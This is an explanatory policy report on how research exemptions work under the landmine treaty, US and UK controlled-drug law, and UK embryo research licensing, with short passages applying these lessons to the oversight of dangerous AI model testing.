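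Retained mines can be useful even if few are used up. A trainer can bury a mine, let recruits find it with a detector and dig it up again for the next class. A country may also reasonably want enough of each model to cover the types its deminers will meet. But governments with unchanging totals have mostly given no such explanation. ICBL-CMC warn that keeping mines for long periods without any permitted use could amount to stockpiling, which the treaty forbids. This is probably a minor concern in Burundi, which has never reported using a mine but has only four, while it is harder to explain why Bangladesh keeps 12,050.

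The totals are also less reliable than they look, because countries report their own and no inspectorate checks them. Kenya's figure dates from 2007 and Djibouti's from 2004. Sri Lanka reported 7,339 mines for 2023 and used 2,304, which should have left 5,035, but it then declared 6,121. It may have acquired about a thousand more without reporting them. At least 13 countries include devices that are not legally mines because they are inert or have no fuze. The survey lists Angola's last 511 mines as used up, although Angola said it had disposed of them because of the weather and their poor condition. The survey's text also lists Oman as a country that has never reported using a mine, but its table shows Oman using 30 in 2024.

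Members have tried to tighten the system without changing Article 3. Under an action plan they adopted in November 2024, each country should review its holdings every year, destroy whatever exceeds the minimum and report on how it uses the rest. If a country sends no information for two years running, as Kenya had done by about 2009, the treaty's president is supposed to "assist and engage" with it.

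### Did the words do any work?

Criticism and publicity have had some effect. The 24 large holders' combined total has fallen by almost half from the 183,155 mines they first declared. Six of them (Türkiye, Bulgaria, Indonesia, Serbia, Romania and Belarus) gave up 19,083 mines as surplus, while Finland and Bangladesh have hardly reduced their holdings. The campaigners have criticised large holdings for years, and the yearly tables make it embarrassing to be near the top. It is hard to say how much of the reduction came from the criticism, because armies also get rid of old ammunition for their own reasons.

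Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then left the treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. Finland gave notice on 10 July 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), and its withdrawal took effect six months later. Of the five countries, only Finland was among the 62 with retained mines, so the withdrawals reduce the total by about 15,500, to roughly 95,000, although Finland's mines still exist and it may now lay them.

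The size of Finland's training stock suggests that the exemption was not the loophole campaigners had feared. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Finland plans to start making one million antipersonnel mines in 2028, and Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million. Finland's training stock is less than 2% of its planned production, far too small to serve as a secret reserve for war. The exemption mattered much less to Finland's defence than the right to withdraw.

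A fixed cap would have dealt with the largest holdings, but it would have ignored each country's need, which the wording of Article 3 was meant to measure. On the latest figures, six members would have exceeded a cap of 5,000 mines per country: Finland, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Türkiye, Greece and Sweden. Sri Lanka has the best claim of the six to a large stock, while Yemen could have kept 3,760 mines, none of which it has used since 2008. A cap of 1,000 would have been stricter but no fairer. Cambodia, which has 1,056 mines and uses hundreds a year, would have exceeded it, while Mali, with 900 mines and no reported use in 2024, would have complied.

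Members could instead base the cap on how many mines each country uses, for example by letting it keep five years' supply. Sri Lanka and Cambodia would easily meet this limit, but Finland would not. But an army could then protect its stock by blowing up more mines in training than it needed to. Someone would also have to check the usage figures, which now come from the same governments that want to keep the mines.

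The three treaties alone cannot show that numerical limits work better than verbal ones, because the only treaty with numerical limits is also the only one with inspectors. The chemical treaty also combines the two kinds of limit, adding numerical ceilings to a purpose test and a requirement that the quantity be justified. A country with 900 kilograms of nerve agent and no research programme would be under the ceiling but still in breach of the treaty.

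Numerical limits clearly give inspectors and researchers more certainty. An inspector who finds 12 kilograms at a site with a limit of 10 doesn't need to decide whether the science was any good, as the judges in the whaling case nearly had to. A chemist who makes 80 grams in a year knows that no international declaration is due. The landmine treaty sets no number and allows only the minimum "absolutely necessary", so nobody can tell Cambodia whether its 1,056 mines are within the limit.

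### What could be counted in AI testing

Quantity limits suit things that are scarce, measurable, and more harmful in larger amounts. Computing power meets these conditions fairly well, and proposals to restrict advanced AI often set thresholds based on how much of it is used to train a model. These thresholds restrict building models but do little to govern testing a model that already exists.

A finished model is easy to multiply, like a germ and unlike a landmine, because its weights are a computer file that anyone with one copy can duplicate. A cap on copies would achieve nothing for a downloadable model like gpt-oss. It makes more sense for a closed model, particularly a version that its developer has trained to stop refusing dangerous requests. A regulator could require the developer to keep that version at one approved site, as a country does with most of its production of Schedule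 1 chemicals. Counting sites is easier than counting copies, although the regulator would still have to trust or inspect the site's security.

Regulators could also count what a test produces. They could permit someone checking whether an image model can make illegal pictures to generate a fixed number of them, then use a log to check that the tester kept to the limit. Counting works badly for cyberattacks, because the danger depends much more on whether a program works than on how many programs the test produces. A single program that breaks into a widely used system can do enormous damage.

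Another possibility is to limit the number of attempts, but a low limit would make the tests worse. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts on average, and attempts are independent. A tester capped at 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it even once. The tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. A tester who stopped at 100 might well report that the model was safe, but criminals who got hold of it would have no cap.

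The chemical treaty's 100-gram threshold determines when a laboratory must get its government's approval and declare its work, but research above that amount is still allowed. An AI regulator could use a threshold on the number of attempts in the same way, which would be better than using it as a cap. Small tests could go ahead under general rules, while anyone planning 3,000 attempts at a cyberattack would be asked to register the project, explain why it needed that many and keep logs for an inspector. Testers could evade the threshold by splitting a large project among several small teams, so the regulator would have to count attempts across the whole project.

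## Controlled drugs: registered researchers and "research use only" labels

American law offers two different ways to claim that a drug is for research. A pharmacologist who wants to give rats psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms, needs a permit, and officials first examine her qualifications, experiment and laboratory. A company that wants to sell an unapproved weight-loss drug online often just prints "for research use only" on the vial. No official checks the label before the sale, and the company may not know what the buyer will do with the drug.

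The permit comes from the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, covers drugs that the government considers to have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, including heroin, LSD, psilocybin and most cannabis. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) decides who may work with them. The label relies on a separate law on medicines, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces.

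### Getting permission to study psilocybin

The pharmacologist starts with her university's and state's requirements, which vary. She may have to register with the state health department and let state officials inspect her laboratory, according to *Synthetic Opioids*, a 2021 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

She then applies to the DEA, pays $296 for a registration that normally lasts a year, and submits a protocol. eCFR's *Research protocols*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires the protocol to list her publications, the purpose of the study, the amount of psilocybin she needs, the number and species of animals, the dose, the length of the project and how she will keep the drug secure. If she wanted to test psilocybin on people, she would submit an application to the FDA to investigate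 a new drug instead of the protocol.

eCFR's *Registration of Manufacturers, Distributors, and Dispensers of Controlled Substances* sets deadlines for the next steps. The DEA has seven days to forward the application to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS then has 21 days, or 30 for a clinical trial, to decide whether the applicant is competent and the protocol has scientific merit. The FDA, which is part of HHS, has an internal procedure that assigns this review to the Controlled Substance Staff. HHS must also consult the DEA about preventing diversion of the drug from legal research into illegal use.

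Meanwhile, DEA field staff inspect the laboratory and check the backgrounds of everyone who will handle the drug. If HHS approves, the DEA must issue a certificate within 10 days unless it finds a legal ground for refusal, such as a drug felony. The deadlines add up to 38 days for the rat study and 47 for a clinical trial, but HHS's deadline starts running only once it has a complete protocol.

Once registered, the pharmacologist must keep the psilocybin in a securely locked, solidly built cabinet and record what she receives and uses. The DEA can inspect her laboratory and suspend or revoke her registration. The registration is in her name and covers only the Schedule I drugs for which she has an approved protocol. A substantially different experiment needs a supplemental protocol, which goes through the same review. If she needs more psilocybin for an approved experiment, she sends the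 DEA a request by registered mail. She may buy the extra amount as soon as she gets the delivery receipt but may not use it until the FDA approves the request.

Unlike Japan's whaling permits, this system separates the applicant from the people who judge the application. It also separates the scientific review from the security review, so police officers don't have to decide whether an experiment is worth doing.

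### Do permits deter research?

Scientists have complained about this system for years. GAO's *Drug Control*, a 2024 report on psilocybin, drew on interviews with two universities and two research institutes that sponsor psilocybin studies. One university said it needed a separate registration for each building involved in a study. Another organisation said the requirements took up staff time and caused delays but did little to prevent misuse. A researcher complained that emails to DEA headquarters bounced or went unanswered.

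The DEA replied that it requires separate registrations because moving a drug between locations creates a security risk. It said that the longest delays usually come from waiting for applicants to complete their paperwork, which requires only information they should already have. But Marijuana Moment, a cannabis news site, reports that the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), a federal research agency, told Congress that DEA field agents and research institutions interpret the requirements differently. Applicants may therefore be slow partly because they can't tell what counts as complete paperwork.

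NIDA also told Congress that the rules can "deter or prevent scientists from pursuing such work". According to TechTarget, its director, Nora Volkow, said that even experienced researchers found it time-consuming to get a new registration, add a drug or change a protocol. TechTarget also reports that many laboratories have to pay for expensive security changes.

All of this is testimony, mostly from people with an interest in easier rules, and none of it measures how many studies the permit prevented. GAO also obtained the DEA's counts of active Schedule I research registrations, which provide a rough check. The last column below subtracts psilocybin registrations from the total.

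| Fiscal year | All Schedule I drugs | Covering psilocybin | Not covering psilocybin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 693 | 32 | 661 |
| 2019 | 820 | 47 | 773 |
| 2020 | 832 | 65 | 767 |
| 2021 | 804 | 100 | 704 |
| 2022 | 819 | 148 | 671 |
| 2023 (to March) | 842 | 181 | 661 |

Psilocybin registrations rose more than fivefold in about five years, so the permit doesn't stop a field that attracts enough money and interest. Other registrations peaked in 2019, then fell by about 14%, back to their starting level. The permit may have caused some of that fall, but the pandemic may have too, and some researchers probably added psilocybin to their existing registrations. The counts also leave out everyone who never applied. It seems safe to conclude that the permit makes research slower and more expensive, but nobody knows how much research it prevents.

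The benefit is just as hard to measure. The DEA closed 13,889 investigations involving Schedule I drugs from 2018 to 2023, and psilocybin was the most serious drug in only 24 of them. The figures don't show whether any of the 24 involved a laboratory, and a low rate of diversion could mean either that researchers are trustworthy or that the locked cabinets work.

### Fifty years with one cannabis grower

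A researcher with a permit still needs a legal supplier. From 1968 the University of Mississippi grew cannabis for the federal government, and until 2021 it was the only legal domestic source for American researchers. Scientists complained that its cannabis was weaker than what people bought in shops, which made it a poor guide to the effects of ordinary use.

The DEA long defended the monopoly by citing the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty under which a government agency must license cannabis growers and buy their crops. In 2016 it agreed to end the monopoly and invited other growers to apply. Scottsdale Research Institute, which wanted to grow cannabis for its own clinical trials, sued in June 2019, complaining that the agency had not processed any of the applications. In December 2020 the DEA published new rules, *Controls To Enhance the Cultivation of Marihuana for Research*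 (2020), and in 2021 it registered the first new growers, about five years after it had invited applications.

A rule from April 2026 suggests that the treaty requires little. Under it, the DEA buys a medical cannabis grower's crop at a nominal price and sells it back at the same price plus a fee. If this satisfies the treaty, the treaty never required limiting production to one grower. The DEA's control over supply caused the damage, and reforming researchers' permits would not have repaired it.

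The government has since moved some cannabis out of Schedule I. National Law Review's *Marijuana* (2026) describes an order of 23 April 2026 that moved two categories to the less restrictive Schedule III: FDA-approved products containing cannabis, and cannabis covered by a state medical licence. The order took effect on 28 April, according to Mondaq's *Cannabis Rescheduling* (2026). Cannabis from recreational shops stayed in Schedule I, even when chemically identical to the rescheduled cannabis.

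A wider proposal would move all cannabis to Schedule III. The DEA finished its hearing on the proposal on 15 July (Caceres and Steel, 2026, *Loper Bright Unlikely To Upend DEA Rescheduling Challenges*). By 6 November the DEA and opponents had filed their final briefs, but the judge had not yet issued a decision (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*).

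The April order treats medical cannabis businesses more leniently than scientists in one respect. A state-licensed business that applied for a DEA registration within 60 days could keep trading while it waited, but a scientist who has never held a registration must wait for the certificate before starting. A 2022 law eased the rules somewhat for cannabis researchers by creating a separate registration for them. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces customs and trade law, they can make some changes to a protocol without telling the DEA.

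### The HALT Fentanyl Act: a wider ban with an easier permit

In July 2025, the U.S. Congress's *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) permanently placed a family of chemicals related to fentanyl in Schedule I. Fentanyl is a powerful opioid that doctors use for pain. Drug traffickers can alter its molecule slightly to make a substance that no schedule lists. The Act covers any substance that differs from fentanyl in one or more of five specified ways, unless another part of the schedules already lists it.

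A definition based on structure is clear, but it also covers chemicals that nobody has tested. GAO found in 2021 that the DEA had listed 31 fentanyl relatives by name that would otherwise have fitted the definition. Five of these have medical uses, including remifentanil, which surgical patients receive for pain. In 1985 the DEA temporarily banned two others because of their structure, then lifted the ban a year later after finding no evidence of abuse potential. But HHS had studied 15 substances from the class by March 2021 and concluded that all were active opioids with high abuse potential. Most of the eight research organisations that raised concerns with GAO feared that the ban would discourage work on the untested chemicals, one of which might treat pain or reverse overdoses.

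A group of federal agencies had proposed a faster way to remove harmless members of the class from the ban. HHS would have had to assess four factors instead of the usual eight, and the DEA would have had to act within 90 or 180 days. Congress left this out of the Act, which widened the ban and made the research exemption easier to use for all Schedule I drugs, not only fentanyl.

The main change is a notice procedure for researchers whose drug already has FDA permission for clinical testing, and for those whose work the health, defence or veterans' departments carry out or fund. A researcher who is already registered for Schedule I or II drugs sends the DEA a notice with the name of the drug, the quantity, proof that the study qualifies and proof of state authorisation. She may start 30 days after sending the notice, and BrainFutures' *HALT Fentanyl FAQ* (2026) confirms that she needs no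 further DEA approval. If she has no such registration, the DEA must treat the notice as an application and, within 45 days, either register her or begin formal proceedings to refuse.

This works because the FDA or the federal department funding the study has usually examined it already, so a second review of its merit would add little. The pharmacologist with the rats could use the new procedure if she had a NIDA grant. If a private charity funded her work and nobody had applied to test the drug on people, she would have to use the old procedure. Even under the new procedure, she could possess only the quantity stated in her notice, or in a later notice asking for more.

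Several other changes respond to particular complaints:

- One registration can cover several buildings if they are in the same city or county and belong to the same institution.
- A colleague can work under the pharmacologist's registration if she notifies the DEA and it doesn't object within 30 days, but she could lose her registration for anything the colleague does.
- The DEA no longer has to inspect the laboratory again when she adds another drug from the same schedule or a less strict one, although it still can.
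- If the government adds a drug to Schedule I while she is studying it, and she already has a Schedule I registration, she can continue as long as she applies within 90 days.
- She can make small quantities of the drug for her research after notifying the DEA. Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025) explains that researchers previously had to describe such work in a protocol or in a statement with their application. The change does not let anyone grow cannabis.

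Congress told the Attorney General, who oversees the DEA, to issue rules for all this within six months, by mid-January 2026. Students for Sensible Drug Policy's *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* says that none had appeared by the Act's first anniversary. The group campaigns on drug policy and opposed the wider ban, but its claim is consistent with the federal regulations, because the section on protocols in force in July 2026 had not changed since 2010.

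The Act applies whether or not the rules exist, so in theory researchers can already use the notice procedure, but relying on it is risky. SSDP's *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines* describes a researcher who sent a notice based on a Schedule II registration and filed an ordinary application at the same time. That was prudent, because a scientist who misreads the Act could possess a Schedule I drug illegally. A university's lawyers or a drug supplier may also refuse to treat 30 days without a reply as permission.

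### Britain's Schedule 1

British law also strictly controls Schedule 1 drugs. These include psilocybin and LSD but not heroin, which doctors can prescribe. Under the Misuse of Drugs Regulations 2001, the head of a university or hospital research laboratory may keep heroin for research without a Home Office licence but needs one for psilocybin. David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist at Imperial College London, has argued for years that these licences hold back research on drugs that are less harmful than heroin.

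In 2018 the government moved cannabis-based medicines out of Schedule 1, and in 2025 it announced plans to let some universities and hospitals study Schedule 1 drugs without the licence. The plan would treat psilocybin more like heroin and would rely on the institution's own controls and the other approvals a study needs. It goes further than the American notice procedure, which still requires researchers to tell the DEA about each drug.

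### How a label became a sales method

US law forbids companies to sell a new drug without FDA approval, but it does not ban unapproved medicines in the way it bans Schedule I drugs. Whether a product is a "drug" depends largely on its intended use. A biologist might buy semaglutide, the active ingredient in the weight-loss medicine Wegovy, to study its effect on cells in a dish. A company that actually sells it for that purpose is not selling a medicine, so the "research use only" label can be accurate. By using the label, the company in effect claims a definitional exclusion, meaning that its product falls outside the legal definition of a drug.

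Online sellers have used the same claim to sell to people who want to inject the product. Many sell peptides (short chains of amino acids), including semaglutide, tirzepatide and experimental drugs that have not finished clinical trials. Sellers don't need approval as long as the claim is true, and customers can buy the products without a prescription.

Sellers of recreational "research chemicals", often new stimulants or hallucinogens, have a related reason to print "not for human consumption" on their products. A 1986 law treats a chemical that closely resembles a Schedule I or II drug as a Schedule I drug, but only if someone intends it for human consumption. In 2018 Congress added that the absence of marketing or labelling for human consumption is not enough by itself to show that a product wasn't intended for it.

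The HALT Fentanyl Act avoids this argument for the chemicals it covers by placing them in Schedule I based on their structure, regardless of how the seller labels them. Sellers can't use the label to escape the ban, but honest chemists need a permit to study even harmless members of the class.

### What the FDA found on sellers' websites

The FDA judges a product's intended use from evidence such as its advertising, design and distribution, and does not have to accept the seller's description. Mondaq's *FDA Turns Up The Heat On GLP-1 Dupes* reports that in April 2026 the agency sent warning letters to seven companies over more than 20 products. Five of the companies sold injectable imitations of weight-loss drugs under the labels "for research use only" and "not for human consumption".

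The companies' websites showed that their products were meant for human use. One listed "Weight Loss" as a use, and another told buyers to start at 0.25 mg a week and work up to 2.5 mg, a dosing schedule that someone studying cells in a dish would not need. The companies also sold bacteriostatic water, which people use to dilute a powdered drug before injecting it.

The FDA sent similar letters to at least five sellers in August 2026. Mondaq's *Federal Regulators And State Boards Crack Down On RUO Peptides* (2026) names them and says the agency relied on dosing information, injection instructions and dose calculators on the sellers' websites. Mondaq's *FDA Balances Peptide Policy With Enforcement Against Unlawful Peptide Sellers* (2026) says the sellers' claims included help with sexual problems and possible benefits in treating cancer. One seller, Royal Peptides, offered a "peptide calculator"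 and a guide next to its bacteriostatic water.

These letters state the FDA's view and are not court judgments, although the agency can follow them with seizures or an injunction. They also concern careless sellers. A company that used the same label but gave no dosing advice, leaving customers to find instructions on a forum, would be harder to catch. The FDA could still point to the product's form or to sales to private homes, but it would have to rely on circumstantial evidence. By the time it built a case, people might have been injecting the product for months, with no assurance that it was sterile or contained what the label listed.

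Prosecutors have gone further in at least one case. Shortly before the August letters, a chief executive faced a felony conviction and a long prison sentence for marketing peptides as research products, though the case also involved outright fraud.

States have begun to act against professionals who use these products. In December 2025, Ohio's pharmacy board advised that clinics and medical spas may not possess medicines labelled for research only, even if the patient consents. The label that sellers print to protect themselves is therefore now evidence against Ohio clinics that buy the product. In June 2026, the Alabama medical board told doctors that they may never give patients research-grade peptides.

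The federal government has also opened a legal route for some peptides. An FDA advisory panel reviewed seven in July 2026, as CBS News' *FDA panel reviewing some peptides to consider loosening regulations for unapproved therapies* (2026) reports, and recommended letting pharmacies prepare six. HHS later said it would not take action against licensed pharmacies and doctors who do so under certain conditions, according to RAPS's *HHS will permit compounding of six peptides ahead of formal rulemaking*. The policy does not protect companies that sell vials online to anyone, but patients who want these peptides may now have less reason to pose as researchers.

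### What the permit checks

The DEA knows who the pharmacologist is, how much psilocybin she may have, where she keeps it and what experiment she plans. A supplier can ask for her registration before sending the drug, and an inspector can compare what she bought with what she has used and what is left. She could still lie or steal some of the drug, but she would risk her registration and her career. A research-use label provides none of this information, since it is only a statement about the buyer's plans by a seller who often doesn't know those plans and has a financial reason not to ask.

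Requiring full registration for every chemical a laboratory buys would be excessive. A lighter rule would require sellers to confirm that the customer is a real laboratory and to record the sale. This would stop most people who want to inject the product at home, though it would not assess the merit of the research.

AI developers have used research labels too. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model, under a licence for non-commercial research, and sent the weights only to applicants it approved. About a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Unlike the peptide sellers, Meta had checked its applicants, but it had no equivalent of the locked storage and stock inspections used for controlled drugs. A regulator could approve both a tester and a secure site for a dangerous model, then let new tests begin after a short notice period, as Congress tried to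 do for drug research in 2025.

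## Human embryo research: a licence for each project and a 14-day limit

In Britain, a scientist who wants to experiment on a human embryo needs a licence for that project, and no licence can allow her to grow the embryo for more than 14 days. The rules grew out of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory. After the first IVF birth, in 1978, the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on what the law should allow, and in 1984 the committee recommended licensed research with a 14-day limit. In 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Parliament adopted the committee's plan in 1990.

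### What a licence can allow

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* makes it an offence to create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence, with a maximum sentence of two years. Researchers apply for a licence to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which also regulates fertility clinics. The HFEA cannot license some acts, such as keeping an embryo past the 14-day limit or placing one in an animal, which carry a maximum sentence of ten years. Nobody may transfer a research embryo to a woman.

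Ministers appoint the HFEA's members. Under the 1990 Act, at least a third but fewer than half of the members, not counting the chair and deputy chair, must be doctors, people who have worked with embryos, or people who have commissioned or funded embryo research. The HFEA therefore has experts who understand the applications but can't outvote the other members.

The Act combines a purpose test with a necessity test. HFEA's *Applying for a research licence* lists eight permitted aims, which include treating serious diseases, understanding miscarriage and improving contraception. The work only has to be "necessary or desirable" for one of them, a phrase the 1990 Act has always contained. Parliament originally listed five aims, all related to reproduction or to inherited and congenital conditions. In 2001 it added three more, including increasing knowledge about how embryos develop. The purpose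 test now excludes very little, because almost any competent experiment on an embryo increases that knowledge.

The necessity test is stricter. The HFEA must be satisfied that the research needs human embryos, so it should refuse a scientist who could get the same answer from mice or cells in a dish. The judges in the whaling case declined to read a test like this into the treaty, but Parliament wrote this one into the statute. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* added a similar test for clinics that use embryos to train staff.

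### One project, from application to renewal

In 2015 Kathy Niakan, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied to renew the licence for a project that had used donated IVF embryos since 2005. She also wanted to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable particular genes in embryos and see how this affected their development. HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016) contains the minutes of the decision and the inspectors' report.

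The HFEA sent the application to two outside experts. One could not support it, because Niakan might not get enough normal embryos at the one-cell stage. The other questioned whether the design kept the number of embryos to a minimum, and suggested silencing genes without editing their DNA. Niakan replied with a plan in stages. She estimated how many embryos each stage would need, and would begin a new stage only if earlier results justified it.

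A committee of four, with a bishop as deputy chair, considered the application in January 2016. The members accepted that CRISPR was more likely to succeed than the alternative. They also decided that doubts about the supply of embryos should not affect the licence renewal. That decision is debatable, since an experiment that runs out of embryos may have wasted some, but the staged plan reduced that risk.

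On necessity, the committee found that Niakan wanted to study gene products that mouse embryos lack at the same stage, that human embryos develop differently from those of other species, and that stem cells cannot reproduce everything an early embryo does. Later research supports this reasoning. *Odkryto gen kluczowy dla rozwoju ludzkiego embrionu*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, describes how a Cambridge team switched off a gene called NANOG in human embryos in 2026. The embryos could not form the cells that become the body, but the cells that make the yolk sac were largely unaffected. Mice without NANOG have trouble with both, so the researchers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about humans if they had studied only mice.

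Inspectors had visited Niakan's laboratory in October 2015 and recorded one "major" failing, her lack of ethics approval for the gene editing. She had not started the editing, and the fault was only partly hers. The HFEA wants researchers to get approval from an independent ethics committee before they apply, but the ethics committee had told her to wait for the HFEA. The licence committee renewed the licence on condition that she began none of the new work until she had sent the HFEA proof of ethics approval.

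The licence ran for three years, the legal maximum, and covered storing, keeping and using embryos but not creating them. The laboratory had to label each embryo and could not use it for any other project. Over the previous three years it had received 736 embryos, thawed 367 and found 118 good enough for research. The inspectors' report also lists 149 embryos as "used" in 2014 alone, presumably including some that the laboratory thawed and discarded. A regulator who wanted to cap the number of embryos used would first have to define "use".

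To renew her licence, Niakan would have to satisfy the committee on every point again. In the meantime, its members asked to see the figures she sent the HFEA each year.

One approval cannot show how often the HFEA turns projects down. Even a national count of refusals would be hard to interpret, because HFEA staff advise researchers on how to meet the committee's requirements before they apply. Researchers may drop or redesign a weak project at that stage without it being counted as a refusal.

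### Why the limit is easy to police

At around 14 days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, the first sign of the body's head-to-tail axis. An embryo can split into twins before this stage but rarely afterwards, so some people regard the streak as the start of an individual. The law sets the limit at the appearance of the streak or 14 days, whichever comes first.

Warnock also had a practical reason for choosing a number. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." An inspector can compare the date of fertilisation with the date the laboratory destroyed the embryo, leaving out any time it spent frozen. The inspector does not need to judge the science, and the researcher cannot argue that the experiment was nearly finished. If the law mentioned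 only the primitive streak, somebody would have to look at each embryo and decide whether the streak had appeared.

Enforcement still depends on honest records, because inspectors visit only occasionally and a scientist who grew an embryo for 16 days could write down 13. But colleagues would probably know, and no respectable journal would publish the results.

For 25 years few scientists had reason to break the limit, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for close to 14 days. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Many projects still stay far below it. The Cambridge team that studied NANOG, for example, grew its embryos for no more than six and a half days.

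### The argument over 28 days

In November 2024 the HFEA recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days. PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024) reports that Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, said scientists know little about the third and fourth weeks of development. He said studying them could help explain why some early pregnancies fail and how congenital diseases begin. PET, a charity that supports the change, adds that researchers would learn more from each embryo that patients donate.

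There are also reasons for stopping at 28 days. After about four weeks, researchers can study tissue that women have donated after terminations, so they have less need to grow embryos for longer. Briefly's *Human embryo research*, which excerpts an article in favour of the change, mentions that the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, provides a visible marker at about 28 days. The article places this before neurons and sensations arise. Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, had already argued for 28 days, while calling the existing rule "a shining example" of science policy.

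People who think an embryo has a full right to life reject both limits. Others accept research before the primitive streak appears, but their reason for accepting it doesn't support research in the two weeks after. Another worry is that Parliament would be moving the limit just as scientists became able to reach it, and could be asked to do so again. Supporters can fairly answer that one change in more than 30 years is hardly a slippery slope, but a limit offers little reassurance if it moves whenever it starts to restrict research. The science is also uncertain, because an embryo that has spent four weeks outside a womb may not develop normally.

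An inspector could check a 28-day limit as easily as a 14-day one, so ease of enforcement doesn't favour either side. The law's reference to the primitive streak would be a bigger problem. Thompson confirmed that Parliament would have to remove or change it, and the law would then need a new biological marker or have to rely on the number of days alone. Under the HFEA's plan, researchers would also have to justify going past 14 days in each case, so the necessity test would cover how long embryos are cultured as well as whether they are used.

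Only Parliament can change the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, is reviewing it to inform any reform. The Council's *Reviewing the 14-day rule* describes plans to consult about 200 people in local conversations and up to 110 at a "citizens' summit", without asking them to vote, and to publish the findings in summer 2026. The group overseeing the consultation was still suggesting changes to a draft in April 2026, according to the Council's *14-Day Rule Public Dialogue Oversight Group Minutes* (2026).

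### Embryos made without fertilisation

The 1990 Act originally defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". At the time, scientists knew of no way to make an embryo without fertilisation. In 1996, researchers in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by cell nuclear replacement. They replaced the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of an adult cell and made the egg develop without sperm. Using the same method with human cells would produce a human embryo without fertilisation.

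Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the campaign group ProLife Alliance, asked the courts to declare that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. The group opposed cloning, but a ruling that cloning was unregulated would put pressure on Parliament to ban it. The High Court agreed with Quintavalle in November 2001. Under its ruling, anyone could make cloned human embryos without a licence and keep them for as long as they survived. Within weeks Parliament made it a crime to place one in a woman, but it did not regulate research on them. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously upheld that decision in March 2003.

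Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment in *Quintavalle*, started from Parliament's aim in 1990, which was to control the creation and use of live human embryos outside the body. Parliament had no reason to leave some of them unregulated. He read the words about fertilisation as fixing when the Act began to protect an embryo, not which kinds of embryo it covered. A cloned embryo had essentially the same structure as a fertilised one, so the Act applied. He compared this to an old law about dogs, which a court could not apply to cats but could apply to animals that people came to regard as dogs only after it was passed.

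Quintavalle also argued that if the Act did apply, it banned the technique, because it prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. The judges read that prohibition literally and disagreed, since the technique replaces the nucleus of an egg, which is not yet an embryo. They also read the Act's definition of an embryo broadly enough to include cloned embryos, so the HFEA could license research on them.

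The outcome was sensible, but the law was unclear for more than a year before the courts settled it. Courts usually read criminal laws narrowly so that people can tell in advance what is illegal. Here, two courts gave opposite answers, and a scientist planning this work could not be sure whether she needed a licence.

In 2008, Parliament redefined an embryo as "a live human embryo", including an egg undergoing any process capable of producing one. Ministers can extend this definition by regulations if developments in science make it necessary or desirable, but they cannot add anything that contains animal DNA.

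### Models made from stem cells

Scientists can now grow human stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos, without using an egg, sperm or a cloned nucleus. In 2023 a team in Israel grew one for about eight days and reported that it looked like an embryo of about 14 days, though most attempts failed. These embryo models let researchers study early development in large numbers of samples without using up donated embryos.

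The 1990 Act probably doesn't cover embryo models. Its definition of an embryo is circular, so it doesn't help decide whether a close imitation counts. A court could follow *Quintavalle* and ask whether a model is essentially the same as an embryo. The best evidence would be whether the model could become a baby, but nobody can ethically test that. Chinese researchers who put monkey embryo models into female monkeys saw early signs of pregnancy in some of the females, but no fetus developed.

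Ministers could use their power to add embryo models to the definition of an embryo, but the existing rules were not written for them. The 14-day count depends on development starting at the beginning, whereas a model can skip the first days and reach the equivalent of day 14 in little more than a week. A limit counted in days would therefore let models develop too far, while one based on the primitive streak would require someone to judge whether a model's version of the streak counted as a real one.

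Cambridge researchers and PET led the drafting of a voluntary code, published in July 2024. Under the code, scientists must never put an embryo model into a human or animal womb. There is no single time limit, so scientists should justify how long they want to grow each model and submit the work to an oversight committee. The code appeared about a year after the most advanced models, far sooner than a new Act could have. But a company that ignored it would commit no offence, and inspectors would have no right to enter its laboratory.

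Regulators and scientists have been working on something firmer. Thompson said in *The special status of the embryo 40 years after the Warnock report* that the mismatch between science and the law called for more flexible rules, and in January 2025 HFEA (2025) asked its board to decide how a reformed law should treat embryo models. Later that year, the International Society for Stem Cell Research said in guidelines that every project should have a scientific reason and a defined end point. In September 2026 the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues proposed an ethical framework, which Starr (2026) introduces in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* A law could follow this approach and regulate models by their morally relevant features, such as the beginnings of a nervous system, instead of by how scientists made them. Such a law would cope better with new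 techniques, but compliance would be harder to check than a date in a logbook.

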